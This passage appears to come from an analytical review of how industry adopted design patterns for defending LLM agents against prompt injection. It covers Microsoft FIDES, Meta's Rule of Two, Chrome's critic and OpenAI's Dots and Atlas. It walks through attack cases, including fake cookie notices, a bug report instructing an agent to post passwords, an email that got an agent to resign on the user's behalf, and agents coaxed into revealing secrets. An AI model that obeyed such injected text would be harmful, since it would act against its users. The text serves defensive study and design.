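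False screen content can still make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan. For example, many plans include a step for closing cookie notices. If an advertisement looks like such a notice, the quarantined model may report it as one, and the agent then follows its plan, clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The possible harm depends on what else the plan contains. An attacker who wants to divert a bank transfer would need to fool the model at several specific points.

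CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and what it does depends on the screen, which an attacker may have altered. Foerster and colleagues ran their system without policies and tried two cross-checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to verify the first model's reading of the screen. They found attacks that passed both. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate work.

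## How practitioners took up the paper

The paper won early praise, and a security consultancy soon implemented all six patterns in code. Several large companies now recommend or sell similar designs, but they mostly credit other research. OpenAI and others have released general-purpose agents that do not follow the paper's rule.

### An early endorsement

Willison reviewed the paper on 13 June 2025, three days after it appeared, and called it "an excellent addition to the literature on prompt injection". He was most impressed that the authors openly limit what an agent can do, which he described as "not a popular trade-off". He puts their rule more bluntly, assuming that once a model has read an attacker's text, the attacker controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls. He had reservations about the 30-character function names and found the account of context-minimization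 unclear.

Willison named prompt injection and has written about it ever since, so his approval is some evidence of the paper's quality. He also had a stake in the paper, which adopts his dual LLM design and credits him for it. He reviewed it early, when he could judge its reasoning but not how the patterns work in practice.

### Working code

The consultancy Reversec published its code in August 2025. ReversecLabs' *Secure LLM Agent Design Patterns* contains a small chat application for each pattern.

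The plan-then-execute example shows how software can enforce a model's plan. The plan has a placeholder for each argument left open, such as the body of the email to John. After reading the calendar, the model proposes the complete call, and the orchestrator compares each argument with the plan. It accepts any text in place of a placeholder, but if the model has changed a fixed argument, such as the recipient, the orchestrator reports a violation and halts the run.

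The code-then-execute example adds a rule against mixing sources. The software records the origin of each piece of text that a tool returns, and text made by joining two pieces keeps both origins. Before the program passes text to the quarantined LLM, the software counts the text's untrusted sources and stops the program if there is more than one. An instruction in a stranger's email therefore can't make the model copy out a confidential calendar entry, because the model never receives the two together. The rule is much cruder than CaMeL's policies. It would also stop a legitimate attempt to draft a reply from an email and the calendar, and it doesn't prevent a malicious email from distorting its own summary.

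The context-minimization example may help readers who shared Willison's confusion. A user asks a medication chatbot about side effects and adds an instruction to say that the drug cures everything. The first model returns only the number of the relevant leaflet section. Software fetches that section, and a second model writes the answer without seeing the user's message. The user might still manipulate the first model into choosing the wrong section.

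Reversec presents the applications as minimal demonstrations for teaching. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report no implementations of their case studies, so the applications are useful for showing that an outside engineer could build every pattern from the paper's description. They don't show how the patterns hold up against real users or persistent attackers.

A month later, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt published *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a longer guide to plan-then-execute for developers, with code for the popular agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They advise giving the agent only the tools it needs for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a cost and then email the result, the agent has no email tool during the calculation, so an injection at that point cannot make it send an email.

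The guide is weak evidence of the paper's influence, since it credits other work when discussing control-flow integrity. It also recommends plan-then-execute for reasons unrelated to security. A large model plans only once, and cheaper models or ordinary code can do the rest, which saves money and makes the agent more predictable. Many developers may have chosen the pattern without thinking about injection.

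Some of the guide's options are also less strict than the paper's. For example, the guide suggests letting an agent revise its plan when a step fails. This makes the agent more useful, but an attacker can influence the new plan if the planner sees what the tools returned.

### Guidance from large companies

Microsoft (2025) cited the paper in a July article on its defences against prompt injection. The article listed the patterns among the research behind Microsoft's next generation of defences and described them as a way to block injections deterministically "in specific scenarios". This endorsement is not independent, because Andrew Paverd of Microsoft co-wrote the paper.

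The article also presents the patterns as research, separate from the defences Microsoft already uses. Those include markers around untrusted text, a detector, access controls and blocks on known ways of leaking data. Where these are not enough, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, its Copilot assistant can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a general guide for organisations, recommends keeping untrusted content away from planning and processing it in a quarantined environment. These are the central ideas of the dual LLM pattern, though the guide does not name the paper. It also recommends detectors, monitoring and human approval, and warns of extra complexity, delays and false alarms.

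OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, also released its *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) in July and a list of the top ten risks for agents (OWASP, 2025) in December. Both show that developers wanted this kind of help, but their timing alone does not link them to the paper.

Meta arrived at a similar limit by another route. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) concerns three properties of an agent:

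- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session, unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. Meta credits the inspiration to a rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, and to Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" of agent capabilities.

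Meta's rule is easier to apply than the six patterns, because developers only have to work out what their agent can read and do. It is also less strict in one important case. Meta would allow an email assistant to read both strangers' messages and the private inbox if the assistant can send new emails only to trusted recipients. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reject a similar arrangement because it still permits forged requests to the user's coworkers. Meta says its rule is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences of an injection.

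### Designs in released software

In May 2026, Microsoft added a system called FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how private it is. The instructions may fool the agent into reading the file, but the software then treats the whole run as private. The comment tool accepts only public material, so the software blocks the comment or requires a person's approval.

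By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text behind a variable name and has a quarantined LLM process it, much like the dual LLM pattern. However, Microsoft credits a separate FIDES paper by Costa and colleagues from May 2025, a month before the design patterns paper.

Microsoft calls FIDES experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they forget to label a data source, FIDES treats its contents as trusted and public, which can leave a security gap. It can also label too much as untrusted. Once the main model has read something untrusted, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text.

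Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can browse on the user's behalf, and it includes a component called the User Alignment Critic that is loosely related to the dual LLM pattern. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the component was partly inspired by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, both of which are older than the design patterns paper. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature.

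Chrome's designers departed from the dual LLM pattern's central rule by letting the planner read web pages. The planner proposes each action, and the critic approves or vetoes it. The critic sees a description of the action but not the page, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. The attacker can still influence what the planner proposes, and the critic may misjudge the proposal, so the design does not guarantee control-flow integrity. But the agent can change course after reading a page, which CaMeL's fixed programs could not do in the AgentDyn tests.

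Chrome also limits which websites the agent may use for a task. It asks for confirmation before the agent visits a banking site or signs in with a saved password, and the agent tries to pause before making a payment or sending a message. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of these boundaries.

### Why OpenAI relies on training and confirmation

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably secure general-purpose agents such as OpenAI's Dots. Each dot has its own computer, works across the apps its user connects and takes on ongoing responsibilities. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 and opened them in December to subscribers paying $20 a month.

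OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists safeguards that include a protected workspace, rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Since December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords if the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can allow many later actions in that account. OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it.

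In December 2025, OpenAI explained how it was defending the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". A browser agent is useful because it can visit almost any site and do most of what its user can, but this also exposes it to a practically unlimited range of hostile text. OpenAI therefore tries to find attacks before outsiders do. It trains a model to attack the agent, lets that model try out attacks in a simulator, and then trains the agent to resist the ones that worked.

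One of these attacks was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Plan-then-execute would probably have prevented this, because a plan based on the request would have had no step for writing to the chief executive. OpenAI's argument is stronger for open-ended tasks than for requests like this one. A general-purpose agent could in principle commit to a plan in advance whenever the request allows and rely on training for other requests.

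By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from prompt injection. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because some customers will deceive the worker. ChatGPT has a comparable control called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

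OpenAI still regards this as a second line of defence. It says, without giving figures, that most attacks it knows of fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* that in June the company added a stricter Lockdown Mode, which it considers necessary for only a small set of users. Anthropic also combines training with monitoring, using the injection probes described in its system cards.

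OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The last recommendation resembles the paper's advice to developers, since a specific request leaves less for an attacker to influence. But avoiding broad instructions is hard to reconcile with Dots, which look for ways to help before the user asks, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

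### Agents that somebody else built

An organisation that buys an agent usually cannot change its design. Hirschberg (2026), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection*, argues that the patterns therefore help people who write agents but not those who run agents written by others. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells software for monitoring agents as they run, and the article promotes that software.

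Hirschberg finds that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede a remaining weakness in eight of their ten case studies. For example, text in a job applicant's résumé can still raise its ranking. Hirschberg says the patterns fix which tool an agent calls (the "verb") but leave the arguments open (the "object"). This is broadly right but overstated, because a plan can also fix an argument, such as John Doe's address, and CaMeL's policies can check arguments. The count of eight is also debatable, because Hirschberg uses the map-reduce design for the file assistant rather than the stricter action-selector.

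The practical objection holds regardless of the exact count. The developer chooses the pattern, but the operator has to deal with the attacks it leaves open. Hirschberg recommends that operators narrow the agent's permissions, restrict its network connections and compare its actions with its past behaviour. An ordinary check can confirm that an email address is valid but not that it is the right one, whereas ARMO's software would flag an address the agent has never written to.

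Hirschberg reports how much computing power the software uses, but not how many attacks it catches or how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms could be a serious problem for an email assistant, since people often write to new addresses for good reasons. The software also cannot observe agents that run on the vendor's own servers, and Hirschberg says customers have to rely on their contract for those.

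NVIDIA has tested some of the other controls. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how its security testers attacked several agents over six months. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack. Strict limits on outgoing connections forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

Network limits did not protect passwords and access keys that the agent could read, because the testers often coaxed agents into revealing them in the chat. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping these secrets in a separate store and issuing short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. It also advises operators to run commands in a sandbox and allow software packages only from approved sources, because installing a malicious package can run an attacker's code.

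Operators can apply many of these controls without rewriting the agent if it runs on systems they manage. The controls limit what a hijacked agent can reach, but must leave it the access it needs to do its work.
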